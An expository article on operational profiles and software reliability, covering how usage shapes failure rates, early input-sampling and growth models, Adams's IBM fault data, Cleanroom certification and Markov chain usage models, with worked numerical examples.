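# Operational profiles and the dependence of software reliability figures on usage

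## What a software failure rate measures

An operational profile describes the kinds of demand a program meets and the probability of each. A demand is one use of the program by a person or a machine, and can be as small as a function call or as large as a whole space mission. Software engineers need the profile because a program fails only when its use reaches a defect, so how often it fails depends on how it is used as well as on its code.

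Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, states that a program's reliability always means its reliability in a particular environment. This matters wherever somebody has to act on a reliability figure. Littlewood gives two examples of reliability requirements. The reactor protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, could fail on no more than one demand in a thousand, and software that flies an aircraft may have to meet a limit of one failure in a billion flight hours.

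### Why a program that does not wear out has a failure probability

Bearings fail because they wear, and identical bearings wear at different speeds, so nobody objects to describing their failures with probabilities. A program does not wear, and if it fails once on some input, it will fail on that input every time until somebody corrects it. Engineers therefore class software failures as "systematic", as distinct from the "random" failures of hardware, and some software experts concluded that probability should not be applied to software failures.

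Littlewood replies that "systematic" describes how a defect produces a failure, whereas the people who depend on the program care about when failures occur. In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency, Littlewood and Strigini (1997) attribute the uncertainty about when failures will occur to the assessor not knowing which inputs make the program fail or which inputs will arrive. Even an engineer with a complete list of the failing inputs could not say when a customer will type one of them.

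A failure is an event in operation in which the program does not do what its users require. A fault is a defect in the program, and it may go untriggered for years. An oracle is the procedure, human or automatic, that decides whether an outcome was a failure. Real oracles miss some failures and classify some correct outcomes as failures.

The theory requires the same input to give the same output every time, so an input must include everything that affects the result: what the user types, what earlier work left in memory, the load on the computer, and the order in which data arrive. A flight control program reads its sensors repeatedly, and each reading is close to the last, so it often makes sense to treat a long series of readings as a single input.

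"Fault" is the least well defined of the terms. Programmers identify a fault by what they changed to make a failure go away, but *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) points out that endless other changes would have had the same effect. Two teams debugging the same program could therefore list different faults. The set of inputs that a change repairs is much better defined, provided the change causes no new failures. This set, loosely the inputs on which a given fault causes failure, is called a failure region.

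### One program, two failure rates

Write *Q(x)* for the probability that the next demand is the input *x*. Write *F(x)* for the verdict of a perfect oracle, which is 1 if the program fails on *x* and 0 if it does not. The probability of failure on demand, θ, is then

$$\theta = \sum_{x} Q(x)\,F(x)$$

with the sum running over every possible input. Since *F* is 0 wherever the program works, θ is just the total probability of the failing inputs. *Q* comes from the world outside the program, and *F* from the program and its specification. A user who changes habits can raise θ without anybody touching the code. The number of faults appears nowhere in the formula.

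Nobody can list *Q* input by input for a real program. A coarser version groups inputs into operations, which are major tasks that the program completes before returning control. The term comes from John Musa's method for building profiles at AT&T. Multiplying each operation's share of the demands by its own chance of failure and adding the results gives the program's failure rate.

A hypothetical invoicing program has three operations. Saving an invoice fails once in 1,000 times, exporting one fails once in 100 times, and printing never fails. A shop mostly saves invoices, while a bookkeeper mostly exports them.

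| Operation | Chance of failure | Shop's share of demands | Shop's failures per demand | Bookkeeper's share of demands | Bookkeeper's failures per demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.0009 | 0.20 | 0.0002 |
| Export | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.70 | 0.0070 |
| Print | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| All | | 1.00 | 0.0014 | 1.00 | 0.0072 |

The bookkeeper sees about five times as many failures per demand as the shop does from the same program. A customer who only printed would never see a failure, one who only exported would see one failure per hundred demands, and any other mix would give a rate in between. Littlewood and Strigini recommend this calculation for software with distinct modes of operation because it gives a figure for a new customer without new tests, by keeping the failure probabilities and changing the weights.

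The shortcut works only if the failure probability within each operation stays the same from one user to the next. The 0.01 for exporting is itself an average over the mix of invoices people export. Suppose that exporting fails on every invoice in a foreign currency and on no other, and that one exported invoice in a hundred is in a foreign currency. An importer for whom the share is one in ten has an export failure probability of 0.1. If the importer also has the bookkeeper's mix of operations, the total is 0.0702 failures per demand, nearly ten times the bookkeeper's figure, though a comparison of their mixes would show no difference. Three years after the manual, Littlewood wrote more bluntly that it was not then possible to test a program in one environment and use the reliability models to predict how it would do in another. The two positions are compatible because the shortcut depends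 on this condition, and an overall failure record does not show whether the figures for the separate operations will carry over.

A vendor might prefer to quote one failure rate for all customers. If the shop and the bookkeeper make the same number of demands, their average rate is 0.0043. The vendor can use this average to forecast total failures, but it is wrong for either customer. Littlewood and Strigini call the average profile useless for a safety system that needs a separate licence for each plant.

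### Failures per demand and failures per hour

A probability of failure per demand suits a system that waits and then acts, such as a reactor protection system. For a program that runs continuously, engineers more often state a failure intensity, which is the expected number of failures per unit of running time or per unit of work, such as a thousand calls. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, measure running time in processor time rather than calendar time, because a program can't fail when it isn't running. A drawback is that the figure then depends on the processor's speed.

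The choice of unit can change a comparison between users. The shop has 1.4 failures per thousand demands and the bookkeeper has 7.2. But if the shop makes ten demands an hour and the bookkeeper makes two, their hourly failure rates are nearly the same, at 0.014 for the shop and 0.0144 for the bookkeeper.

θ also determines the probability of a run of demands without failure. If the demands are independent draws from one profile and the program does not change, each demand succeeds with probability 1 − θ, and *n* in a row succeed with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. The probability of completing 100 demands without a failure is 0.87 for the shop and 0.49 for the bookkeeper. Over 1,000 demands, it falls to 0.25 for the shop and less than 0.001 for the bookkeeper. For a constant failure intensity λ, the probability of no failure over a time *t* is e^(−λ*t*). This gives the shop an even chance of running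 for 50 hours without a failure. The formula for demands gives the same result, since the shop makes 500 demands in that time.

In practice, runs are often not independent. A first failure may leave corrupted data that makes the next failure more likely. An overloaded computer may fail repeatedly until the load drops. A control program's readings drift gradually, so once they have entered a failure region, they will probably still be inside it a moment later. Failures then come in bursts, and 2,000 test results may carry much less information than 2,000 independent ones. Testers can restart the program between runs or count each burst as one event. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) instead include the assessor's doubts about independence in the calculation and derive conservative bounds on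 θ for a program that has not failed in testing.

### What more tests can correct

In practice nobody knows *F*, so θ has to be estimated from tests. The tester draws demands at random from a test profile meant to match the operational one, runs them, and uses the proportion that fail as the estimate.

A finite series of tests includes some demands and misses others by chance, which causes a sampling error that shrinks as tests accumulate. For the shop, 10,000 tests give an estimate of 0.0014 with a standard error of about 0.0004, and a million tests reduce the error to 0.00004. Tests that reveal no failures can also put a limit on θ. A program with a θ of 0.001 would handle 4,600 independent demands without failure only about one time in a hundred, so 4,600 successes give 99 percent confidence that θ is no worse than 0.001. Littlewood gives this figure of 4,600 demands, and 46,000 for a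 θ of 0.0001.

Profile error is the difference between the assumed operational profile and the one that occurs. Suppose the bookkeeper buys the program based on tests that used the shop's profile. The estimated failure rate is 0.0014, but the bookkeeper's true rate is 0.0072. The gap of 0.0058 is as large after a million tests as after ten thousand, because more testing only narrows the confidence interval around 0.0014. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the same warning for language models and adds that more testing does not correct the mistakes of biased oracles either.

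A tester can get the operational profile wrong even with accurate facts about the users. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a program receives descriptions of hospital patients, of whom 45 percent are male and 10 percent are pregnant. Even if both percentages are accurate, a test generator that draws sex and pregnancy independently will make 4.5 percent of its patients pregnant men. The tester needs the joint distribution, the probability of each combination of values, which is much harder to obtain.

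Another of their examples contains both errors. A control program behaves differently within a narrow band of temperatures, which is estimated to occur 1 percent of the time. A hundred random tests will all miss the band with probability 0.37. The tester can prevent this by reserving exactly one test in a hundred for the band. But if the plant actually spends 3 percent of its time there, every series of tests will include the band only a third as often as it occurs in use.

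The effect of a profile error depends on the failure rate being claimed. If one demand in 10,000 is of a kind the testers left out, and the software always fails on it, that adds 0.0001 to θ. This makes little difference to a claim of one failure in a thousand demands, but it is 100 times the rate in a claim of one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini know of no definitive way to measure how accurate a test profile is, even after the real profile is known. They still advise recording actual use and comparing it with the test profile, since a gross difference at least serves as a warning.

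### Testing to find faults and testing to estimate reliability

In most testing, programmers try extreme values and awkward combinations to make the program fail so that they can repair it. Frankl and colleagues call this debug testing, and it does not sample from an operational profile. In operational testing, the tester draws demands from the profile and waits for failures.

Testing aimed at a suspected weakness can find a particular fault sooner than testing that follows the operational profile. Suppose a tester of the invoicing program suspects its handling of foreign currencies and uses one test in ten to export foreign invoices. The export fault then escapes 50 tests with a probability of about 0.005. Under the shop's profile, a demand hits that fault with probability 0.0005, so the fault escapes 50 tests with probability 0.975 and 1,000 tests with probability 0.61. Frankl and colleagues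 show that, for a program with a single failure region and equal numbers of tests, debug testing can be expected to leave the program more reliable than operational testing would if and only if each debug test is more likely to hit the region than a demand in operation is.

With several failure regions, the comparison between debug and operational testing can reverse, because faults differ enormously in how often use triggers them. Littlewood reproduces E. N. Adams's 1984 data on nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that appears every five years prevents 0.2. A debug tester may therefore remove many more faults than an operational tester and still deliver a less reliable program. Operational testing tends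 to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, though only those that do so under the profile the tester chose. Once a program is very reliable, operational testing is of little use for finding faults to repair, because failures hardly ever occur. Debug testing may still improve such a program, but it cannot show that reliability has improved.

Debug tests do not directly give a reliability figure, because the tester chooses how often each case appears. One test in ten of the invoicing program fails on foreign exports because the tester devoted one test in ten to them. Musa and Ackerman let testers skip repetitive cases to find failures faster, then correct the measured failure intensity by dividing it by a compression factor, which is two in their example. A finer method, importance sampling, weights each result by the ratio of its probability in operation to its probability in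 testing. Foreign exports make up 0.0005 of the shop's demands and 0.1 of the tests, so each of those failures counts as 0.005 of a failure, which corrects the estimate. However, the weights come from the operational profile, so any error in the profile directly affects the estimate.

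## The first models: sampled inputs and failures over time, 1973 to 1984

Engineers built the early models of software reliability in one of two ways. Some sampled a program's inputs and counted how many made it fail. Others recorded when failures occurred while programmers repaired the faults, and projected the trend forward. Both approaches depend on an operational profile, though it is easy to overlook in the second because the formulas don't include it.

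### Nelson's estimate

In the 1970s, Nelson, at the American aerospace company TRW, defined a program's reliability over its inputs. *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation* (Farr, 1983), a guide for the US Navy, describes the model. The set of possible inputs is enormous but finite, because a computer word can hold only a limited number of values. For each input the specification determines a correct output, and the program fails if its actual output differs from this by more than an agreed tolerance. Users choose some inputs more often than others, so Nelson weighted each input by its probability in operation. The reliability is then 1 − θ, where θ is the probability of failure on demand. If all inputs were equally likely, the reliability would be the fraction of inputs that the program handles correctly.

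If *f* of *n* runs drawn from the operational profile fail, the estimated reliability is 1 − *f*/*n*.

Since nobody can give every input its own probability, Nelson suggested dividing the range of each input variable into intervals and estimating how often each interval will occur. In Farr's example, a program takes a distance in nautical miles. If a quarter of the distances in operation will probably exceed 3,500 miles, a quarter of the test inputs should too. Testers who sample each variable separately will still generate combinations that never occur in operation, such as a patient who is both male and pregnant in Littlewood and Strigini's hospital example.

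Nelson also dealt with runs that are not independent, as when a tester increases one input step by step. Each run then has its own distribution over the inputs and its own failure probability, and the probability of completing the series without failure is the product of the runs' individual probabilities of success. The tester therefore needs a profile for every run, and Farr considers establishing even one profile the biggest drawback of the method.

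### Reweighting the results of stress tests

Testers often choose inputs to put a program under stress, and the raw share of failures then makes it look worse than it will be in use. Brown and Lipow proposed a correction in 1975. They divided the inputs into classes and let testers run each class as often as they liked. If class *j* fails *f*ⱼ times in *n*ⱼ runs, and makes up a share *P*ⱼ of the demands in operation, the estimate is

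$$\hat{\theta} = \sum_j P_j\,\frac{f_j}{n_j}$$

Suppose testers run a program 500 times on each of two classes of input, A and B. The program fails once on A and ten times on B. The pooled failure rate is 11 in 1,000, or 0.011, which is a fair estimate for a customer who uses both classes equally. If A makes up 95 percent of a customer's real demands and B 5 percent, the estimate is 0.95 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0029, so the pooled rate is nearly four times too high. For a customer with the opposite mix, the same runs give 0.0191, so the pooled rate is too low.

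The variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \sum_j \frac{P_j^2\,q_j(1-q_j)}{n_j}$$

where *q*ⱼ is the true failure probability in class *j*. Using the observed rates for *q*ⱼ, the standard error in the example is 0.0019, two-thirds of the estimate itself. Almost all of it comes from class A, where the figure rests on a single failure and carries most of the weight. Drawing all 1,000 runs from the operational profile would have given a slightly smaller standard error, 0.0017. The best split makes the runs in each class proportional to *P*ⱼ√(*q*ⱼ(1 − *q*ⱼ)), which here means 858 runs for A and 142 for B, and reduces the standard error to 0.0016. To plan that split, a tester has to guess the failure rates before measuring them.

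The variance formula treats the shares *P*ⱼ as exact. If the customer's real mix is 80/20, the same observed rates give 0.0056, almost twice the estimate. The standard error does not account for this difference.

Brown and Lipow wanted each class to be homogeneous, so that any input in it was as likely to fail as any other. Farr thinks nobody can establish this, and adds that subjective guesses at the *P*ⱼ introduce large errors. A tester can avoid the first problem for a single customer by drawing inputs within each class in the proportions that customer uses them. The class's failure rate is then correct as an average for that customer, but it may be wrong for another who uses the class differently, as the importer in the earlier example did with foreign invoices.

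### Classes that nobody tested

Importance sampling, the weighting method mentioned earlier, makes the same correction one run at a time. Class A makes up 0.95 of use and 0.5 of the tests, so each of its runs has a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. Each run of class B has a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. One failure in A and ten in B add up to 2.9 weighted failures in 1,000 runs, which is again 0.0029 per run.

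Neither version works if testers leave a class out. Brown and Lipow's fraction for that class is zero divided by zero. Importance sampling has no runs from the class to weight, so the total comes out low and nothing in the result shows it. Suppose a third class, C, makes up 2 percent of use, taken from A's share. A and B together still contribute about 0.0029. C could add anything from 0 to 0.02, so θ could be as high as 0.0229 even if the rates for A and B are exactly right. Adding one test of C to the thousand hardly helps, because that test has a weight of about 20, so the estimate rises by 0.02 if it fails and barely moves if it passes.

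An assessor can fill the gap with a prior assumption. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* gives formulas that combine test results, the input distribution and prior beliefs about the failure probability, so an assessor can revise the estimate if the assumed distribution changes. But the estimate for a class with no tests depends entirely on the prior belief. An assessor who considers every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible will expect a failure probability of 1/502 for a class that has passed 500 tests and 1/2 for an untested class. On that assumption, C would add 0.01 to the estimate, more than three times as much as A and B combined.

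Farr describes a model by Sugiura, Yamamoto and Shiino that divides the input space into the "user space", from which testers draw their inputs, and a part they never test. If a repair introduces new faults at random over all the inputs, some land in the untested part. The model can estimate how quickly failures in the user space decline, but Farr knew of nobody who had applied it to a data set.

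### Combining modules

In *A User-Oriented Software Reliability Model* (1980), Cheung divided a program's code into modules instead of dividing its inputs. The reliability of a service in this model depends on the reliability of each module and on how use is distributed over the modules, so a user who never needs the defective parts of a program gets good service.

Wang, Pan and Chen, in *Architecture-Based Software Reliability Modeling*, give the calculation. Number the modules from 1, where every execution starts, to *k*, where it ends. Let *R*ᵢ be the probability that module *i* works on one visit, and *P*ᵢⱼ the probability that control then passes to module *j*. An engineer can estimate *P*ᵢⱼ by counting the transfers from *i* to *j* and dividing by all the transfers out of *i*. The product *R*ᵢ*P*ᵢⱼ is the chance that module *i* works and hands over to *j*. Put these products in a matrix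 *M*. The entries of *M*² are then the chances of getting from one module to another in two steps without a failure, those of *M*³ the chances in three steps, and so on. Adding up paths of every length gives

$$R = R_k\left[\,I + M + M^2 + \cdots\right]_{1k} = R_k\left[(I-M)^{-1}\right]_{1k}$$

where *I* is the identity matrix and the subscript picks out the entry for paths from module 1 to module *k*.

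Take a program with an editor that works on 0.999 of visits, a calculator that works on 0.99, and an exit module that never fails. From the editor, control passes to the calculator with probability *a* and otherwise to the exit. The calculator always returns to the editor. The formula becomes

$$R = \frac{0.999\,(1-a)}{1 - 0.999 \times 0.99 \times a}$$

For a user with *a* = 0.1, who reaches the calculator about once in nine sessions, 0.2 percent of sessions fail. For a user with *a* = 0.8, who reaches it about four times a session, 4.3 percent fail. Cheung also developed sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each module's reliability affects that of the whole system. Improving the calculator from 0.99 to 0.999 would prevent more than three failures per hundred sessions for the second user, but only one per thousand for the first.

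The calculation assumes that the next module depends only on the current one, and that a module is equally reliable whoever uses it. If the second user also enters more difficult numbers, the calculator's 0.99 no longer applies. Other versions of the model relaxed some of its assumptions about structure. Littlewood's *Software Reliability Model for Modular Program Structure* (1979), published a year before Cheung's model, also allowed transfers between modules to fail. Wang and colleagues later extended Cheung's model to modules that run in parallel or back each other up. The Cleanroom engineers built Markov chains from users' actions instead of modules.

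### Failures over time

John Musa of Bell Laboratories thought the input-based approach impractical. In *Software Reliability Modeling*, he objected that any useful program has too many possible inputs to list, and that each would need a weight for its frequency and running time. This is a good objection to listing every input, but Nelson's estimate needs only a sample of them.

Musa's model, published in 1975, relates failures to the processor time a program has used, without describing the program's inputs. It covers the period when testers are finding failures and programmers are correcting the faults that cause them. Software does not wear out, but its failures look random over time because, as Farr explains, the inputs it receives in use vary.

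In Musa's basic model, every repair lowers the failure intensity by the same amount. If the program starts at λ₀ failures an hour and would eventually produce ν₀ failures in all, its intensity after μ failures is λ₀(1 − μ/ν₀). Failures accumulate more slowly as the intensity falls, and after a running time τ the intensity is

$$\lambda(\tau) = \lambda_0\,e^{-\lambda_0\tau/\nu_0}$$

Musa and Okumoto added a second model in 1984, for programs in which some faults cause far more failures than others. Testing usually reaches the troublesome faults first, so later repairs help less. The intensity after μ failures is λ₀e^(−βμ), where β sets how quickly the benefit of repairs declines. Over time this gives

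$$\lambda(\tau) = \frac{\lambda_0}{1+\lambda_0\beta\tau}$$

The choice of model can change a forecast considerably. Suppose a program starts at 10 failures an hour and the first repair removes about 0.1 failures an hour under either model. After 40 hours, the forecast is 0.18 failures an hour under the basic model and 2 under the logarithmic model.

Musa and Ackerman fit the basic model to a project with 98 failures in 11 hours of processor time, which their compression factor of two converts to 22 hours of ordinary use. The model estimates an initial intensity of 13 failures an hour and a total of 105 failures, so the intensity at the end of the test is about 0.85 failures an hour. They put the upper limit on this final intensity at 1.47 failures an hour with 95 percent confidence.

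Musa and Ackerman state both models for a fixed operational profile. In the formulas, only repairs can reduce the failure intensity. In practice, it also falls when testers return to a part of the program that programmers have already corrected, and rises when testers move to a part they have neglected.

A steady test profile can also mislead if it differs from the customer's. For example, a program might have 50 faults in its ordering screens and 50 in its reporting screens, with each fault causing 0.2 failures per hour spent on its screens. The testers spend 95 percent of their time on ordering, and a customer divides the time equally. Both would start with 10 failures an hour. If programmers repair each fault the first time it causes a failure, about one ordering fault and 41 reporting faults remain after 20 hours of testing. The testers would then see 0.6 failures an hour, while the customer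 would see 4.2.

Musa recognised that the estimates depend on representative testing, and warned that their absolute values also depend on the compression factor, which in practice engineers could only take from a similar project. But he regarded the relative values, which show how much progress a project has made, as highly accurate. In the example, even the measured progress is wrong, because the testers measure a sixteenfold improvement and the customer gets less than a threefold one. No single compression factor can correct this, because the two failure intensities match at the start and differ by a factor of seven at the end. Brown and Lipow's weights would give the customer's figure if the testers had recorded failures and hours separately for the two sets of screens, but a growth model uses only the totals. Experiments in the 1990s looked for such effects in real programs. Chen, Mathur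 and Rego found in *Effect of Testing Techniques on Software Reliability Estimates* that the choice of testing method changed the estimates from Musa's basic model.

### Adams's data and the counting of bugs

E. N. Adams of IBM, whose 1984 data covered nine products, wanted to know whether customers should install repairs for faults that had not yet troubled them. The products were among IBM's most widely used and included operating system, database and Cobol software. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reports that Adams examined every failure report over several years and traced each failure to its origin. He also knew how much customers used the products, because IBM charged by machine usage (Jones, *What do we know about software reliability?*, 2020). This made it possible to model each fault as a source of random failures with its own rate.

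Cobb and Mills group the faults into eight classes by rate and average the results over the nine products:

| Average time between failures from one fault, in years of use | Share of faults (%) | Share of failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4 | 0.8 |
| 1,580 | 28.2 | 2.1 |
| 500 | 18.7 | 4.4 |
| 158 | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| 50 | 5.2 | 12.3 |
| 15.8 | 2.5 | 18.7 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 23.7 |
| 1.58 | 0.4 | 30.0 |

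The last column gives each class's share of the failures, calculated by dividing its share of the faults by its time between failures and scaling the results to add up to 100 percent. The pattern was similar across all nine products, and the class with the longest time between failures contained between 31 and 34 percent of the faults in each. IBM could learn of such faults only because it had so many customers. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years on one machine will appear about once a year among 5,000 machines.

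The highest rate in the table is more than 3,000 times the lowest, which conflicts with the basic growth model's assumption that every repair helps equally. Musa and Okumoto's logarithmic model at least allows repairs to become less useful as testing goes on.

Adams's failure rates also undermine the usual practice of judging a program by its faults per thousand lines of code. Mills, Dyer and Linger (1987), in *Cleanroom Software Engineering*, call such counts irrelevant and misleading for reliability. If all faults caused failures equally often, removing half of them would halve the failure rate. But programmers could remove the two classes of faults that cause failures least often, over 60 percent of all faults, and prevent less than 3 percent of failures. Removing the two classes that cause failures most often, only 1.4 percent of faults, would prevent more than half.

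Even an accurate count of faults would not help much. Harlan Mills, who co-wrote that criticism, had earlier proposed estimating the number of faults by deliberately planting some. If testers find 40 of 50 planted faults and also 20 original ones, they have presumably found about four-fifths of the originals too, so there were 25 originals and 5 remain. Farr's main objection is that nobody can check whether planted faults are as easy to find as real ones. But even if the count is right, the five remaining faults would together cause one failure in a thousand years of use if they all belong to Adams's rarest class, and about three a year if they all belong to the most frequent class.

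Adams concluded that most of the benefit of repairs comes from removing, early in a product's life, a small number of faults that often cause failures. Once a product has had several hundred months of use, a typical customer does better to wait for a failure before installing most repairs. Repairs can also introduce new faults. *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* (Hatton, 2001) cites Adams for a figure of about one faulty correction in seven. Cobb and Mills go further, saying that earlier attempts at repair caused most of the failures Adams traced.

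Cobb and Mills also use the data to argue for testing software the way it will be used. They calculate that the next repair from such testing lengthens the average time between failures by 21 times as much as the next repair from coverage testing, in which testers try to exercise every path through the code. The calculation assumes that coverage testing finds faults that rarely cause failures as easily as those that often do, and that the test profile matches real use.

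The rates in the table are averages over many customers. Suppose a fault affects only one installation in 10,000, but causes two failures a year there. Its average rate is one failure in 5,000 years of use, so it belongs in the rarest class. Repairing it would hardly change the average customer's failure rate, but would spare the affected customer two failures a year.

Some engineers still found fault counts more useful than failure rates. In a panel discussion reported in *Reliability Measurement* (Sheldon, Kavi and colleagues, 1992), Ralph Brettschneider of Motorola argued that reliability models had only two outputs of real value, the number of defects left and the amount of testing needed to find them. William Everett of AT&T, answering the same questions, said that customers care about how often failures happen and what they cost, and that fault counts mainly describe the development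 process. Adams's data support Everett on what customers experience. Fault counts are still useful to vendors, because, as James Yu of AT&T noted, they help in planning how many support staff a product will need after release.

Few later researchers have had data like Adams's. Jones notes that most fault data sets include no measure of use, not even the number of users. Without one, a long list of reported faults may mean that a program is bad or only that it is widely used. *Call graph neighbourhood and fault prediction* (2026) repeats the complaint and describes reliable fault prediction as almost impossible without knowing how many people use a program and how they use it.

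## Cleanroom and Markov chain usage models, 1987 to 1995

Cleanroom, a process that Harlan Mills and others developed at IBM's Federal Systems Division, requires engineers to describe a product's expected use in advance, whereas IBM learned how much its customers used a product only after selling it. Mills and colleagues want a specification to state both what the program does and how probable each pattern of use is.

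### Programming without running the program

The name Cleanroom comes from hardware manufacturing, where a clean room keeps contamination out so that nobody has to remove it later. Cleanroom developers deliver a system in increments, typically of 5,000 to 15,000 lines, and argue in team reviews that each piece of code does what its specification requires. They never run or even compile the code themselves.

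Linger's *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software* lists the questions reviewers ask. For an "if" statement, they ask whether one branch gives the intended result whenever the condition is true, and whether the other does so whenever it is false. For a loop, they ask three questions, including whether it always ends. Every member of the team must agree on every answer. The number of questions is limited even when the number of paths through a program is not, and a short procedure in the paper has 15.

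A separate certification team measures the program's reliability. It prepares tests from the specification and the expected usage, without looking at the code. It compiles each increment, adds it to the earlier ones, runs tests drawn at random from the expected usage, and reports failures to the developers, who fix them.

### Certifying a mean time to failure

The certified figure is a mean time to failure, often counted in uses of the program. A program that fails on one use in 200 has a mean time to failure of 200 uses. Measuring it is awkward during development, because every repair creates a new version and testers may run each version only a few times before the next repair. Currit, Dyer and Mills (1986), in *Certifying the reliability of software*, pooled the results from successive versions with a growth model. After *c* changes, the model gives

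$$\mathrm{MTTF} = M R^{c}$$

where *M* is the mean time to failure at the start and *R* is the factor by which each change improves it. The logarithm of the mean time to failure then rises in a straight line, which the certification team can fit to the times between failures.

If *M* is 10 uses and *R* is 1.5, the model gives 577 uses after ten changes. If *R* is 1.4, it gives 289, so a small error in *R* can halve the result. In a real project that Cobb and Mills describe, one version ran for 16 test cases before failing and the next ran for 560. For the version after that, which nobody had yet tested, the model predicted 233, or a reliability of 0.9957 per use.

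Poore, Mills and Mutchler (1993) show in *Planning and Certifying Software* how far such predictions can go beyond the evidence. When *R* is well above 1, the predicted mean time to failure is roughly *R* − 1 times the total number of tests. With an *R* of 3, a team could certify a mean time to failure of about twice the total number of tests it had run.

The alternative is to test one fixed version. By Poore and colleagues' figures, 230 tests without a failure give 90 percent confidence in a reliability of 0.99. But a program with a mean time to failure of 500 uses, five times the goal, would fail at least one of those tests, and so be rejected, more than a third of the time. Allowing up to two failures in 531 tests gives the same confidence and rejects that program less than 10 percent of the time.

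Mills and colleagues admit that nobody can know whether *M* and *R* are correct. They propose that developer and customer agree on the formula in advance as part of their contract, much as a bank's net worth is calculated by an agreed method. This protects both sides from arguments about the method, but the result can still be wrong, including through an error in the expected usage. Poore and colleagues note that the confidence level does not cover such an error.

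### Results of the early projects

Linger reports an average of 3.3 errors per thousand lines in over half a million lines of Cleanroom code, counting every error from the first run to the end of testing. Ordinary programs typically have 30 to 50 per thousand when they enter unit testing, in which programmers test each part separately. These are some of the projects:

| Project | Lines of code | Errors per thousand lines |
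|---|---|---|
| IBM helicopter flight control | 33,000 | 2.3 |
| IBM tool for restructuring Cobol programs | 85,000, of which 52,000 new | 3.4 |
| NASA satellite control | 40,000 | 4.5 |
| IBM system product | 107,000 | 2.6 |
| Martin Marietta documentation system | 1,820 | 0 |

The Cobol tool had 0.1 failures per thousand lines after release, and its maintenance and customer support required less than one full-time person. Mills and colleagues add that Cleanroom teams found over 90 percent of defects before the first run, compared with the usual 60 percent.

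The figures are not entirely consistent. Cobb and Mills give 3.3 errors per thousand lines for the satellite project and describe it as 30,000 lines long. More seriously, nearly all the results count errors per line, the measure that Mills and colleagues dismissed as irrelevant to reliability. Dyer likewise bases certification on failure-free running rather than error-free code in his slides in *Cleanroom Software Development Process*.

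Cobb and Mills report a certified reliability of 0.9978 for one project, a 12,000-line research program. Testers found 36 failures in 989 test cases, or about one in 27, but the certified figure implies one in 455. Repairs made during testing presumably explain most of the difference.

The best comparison of Cleanroom with ordinary methods comes from a University of Maryland experiment reported in *Cleanroom Software Development* (Selby, Basili and Baker, 1986). Fifteen student teams built the same electronic mail system. Ten teams used Cleanroom in 1982, and five tested and debugged their own programs in 1983. The researchers asked eleven experienced users of a university mail system how often they used each function, then generated 50 random sessions from the answers for each team's final program.

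The Cleanroom programs passed a higher percentage of sessions when repeats of the same failure were not counted. With repeats included, the advantage was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.13). Users experience the repeats too, so the second comparison is a better indication of reliability. The Cleanroom teams met more of the requirements, and all ten made every scheduled delivery, compared with two of the other five.

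Selby and colleagues thought that reviewing the whole program evenly had made the Cleanroom programs less sensitive to the operational profile, but they tested those programs under only one profile. Their experiment also could not show what certification contributes, because both groups received the same independent random testing.

### From a list of inputs to a chain

A certification team must turn expected usage into tests. In Linger's simplest example, a program accepts four commands, and expected usage is 32 percent update, 14 percent delete, 46 percent query and 8 percent print. A random number from 0 to 99 selects each command, and six commands make a test. Each command has the same probability at every point in the test, regardless of which commands came before.

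A real user's next action depends on what they have just done. James Whittaker developed a method that accounts for this in his doctoral dissertation, *Markov chain techniques for software testing and reliability analysis* (1992), and published more on it with Jesse Poore in 1993. The method describes usage as a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move between them. Unlike Cheung's earlier chain of program modules, a usage chain describes what the user sees and does, so engineers can build it before the code exists.

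Whittaker and Thomason (1994), in *A Markov Chain Model for Statistical Software Testing*, build a chain for a menu with five items. The user moves a cursor with the arrow keys and presses Enter to select an item. Three of the items do nothing until the user has chosen a project. The effect of pressing Enter therefore depends on where the cursor is and whether the user has chosen a project, so the menu needs ten states, one for each combination of cursor position and project status. The chain also has one state for each of four other screens, one for the program before it starts, and one for after it ends, which brings the total to 16.

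The engineer then draws an arrow for every input a user can make in each state and gives each arrow a probability. The probabilities can come from recordings of people using an earlier version or a prototype. The engineer counts how often users took each arrow and divides by the number of times they left the state where the arrow starts. Without such data, Whittaker and Thomason give every arrow out of a state the same probability.

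To generate a test, a computer starts at the beginning of the chain and picks arrows at random according to their probabilities until it reaches the end. The inputs along the way form one test session. When the probabilities are based on recorded use, sessions on the menu average 20.1 steps, with a standard deviation of 15.8. At five seconds per input, Whittaker and Thomason expect testers to need about 21 minutes to visit every state and 63 minutes to cover every arrow.

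### A chain of four states

A simplified version of the invoicing program has four states. A user opens the program and reaches the menu. From there, the user edits an invoice or closes the program. After editing, the user exports the invoice or returns to the menu, and exporting always leads back to the menu.

| From | To Menu | To Edit | To Export | To Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
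| Edit | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Export | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To generate a session, the tester draws a random number between 0 and 1 at each choice. At the menu, a number below 0.8 means editing. After editing, a number below 0.8 means returning to the menu. The draws 0.37, 0.91 and 0.85 produce a session in which the user opens the program, edits, exports, returns to the menu and closes the program. This session has probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032.

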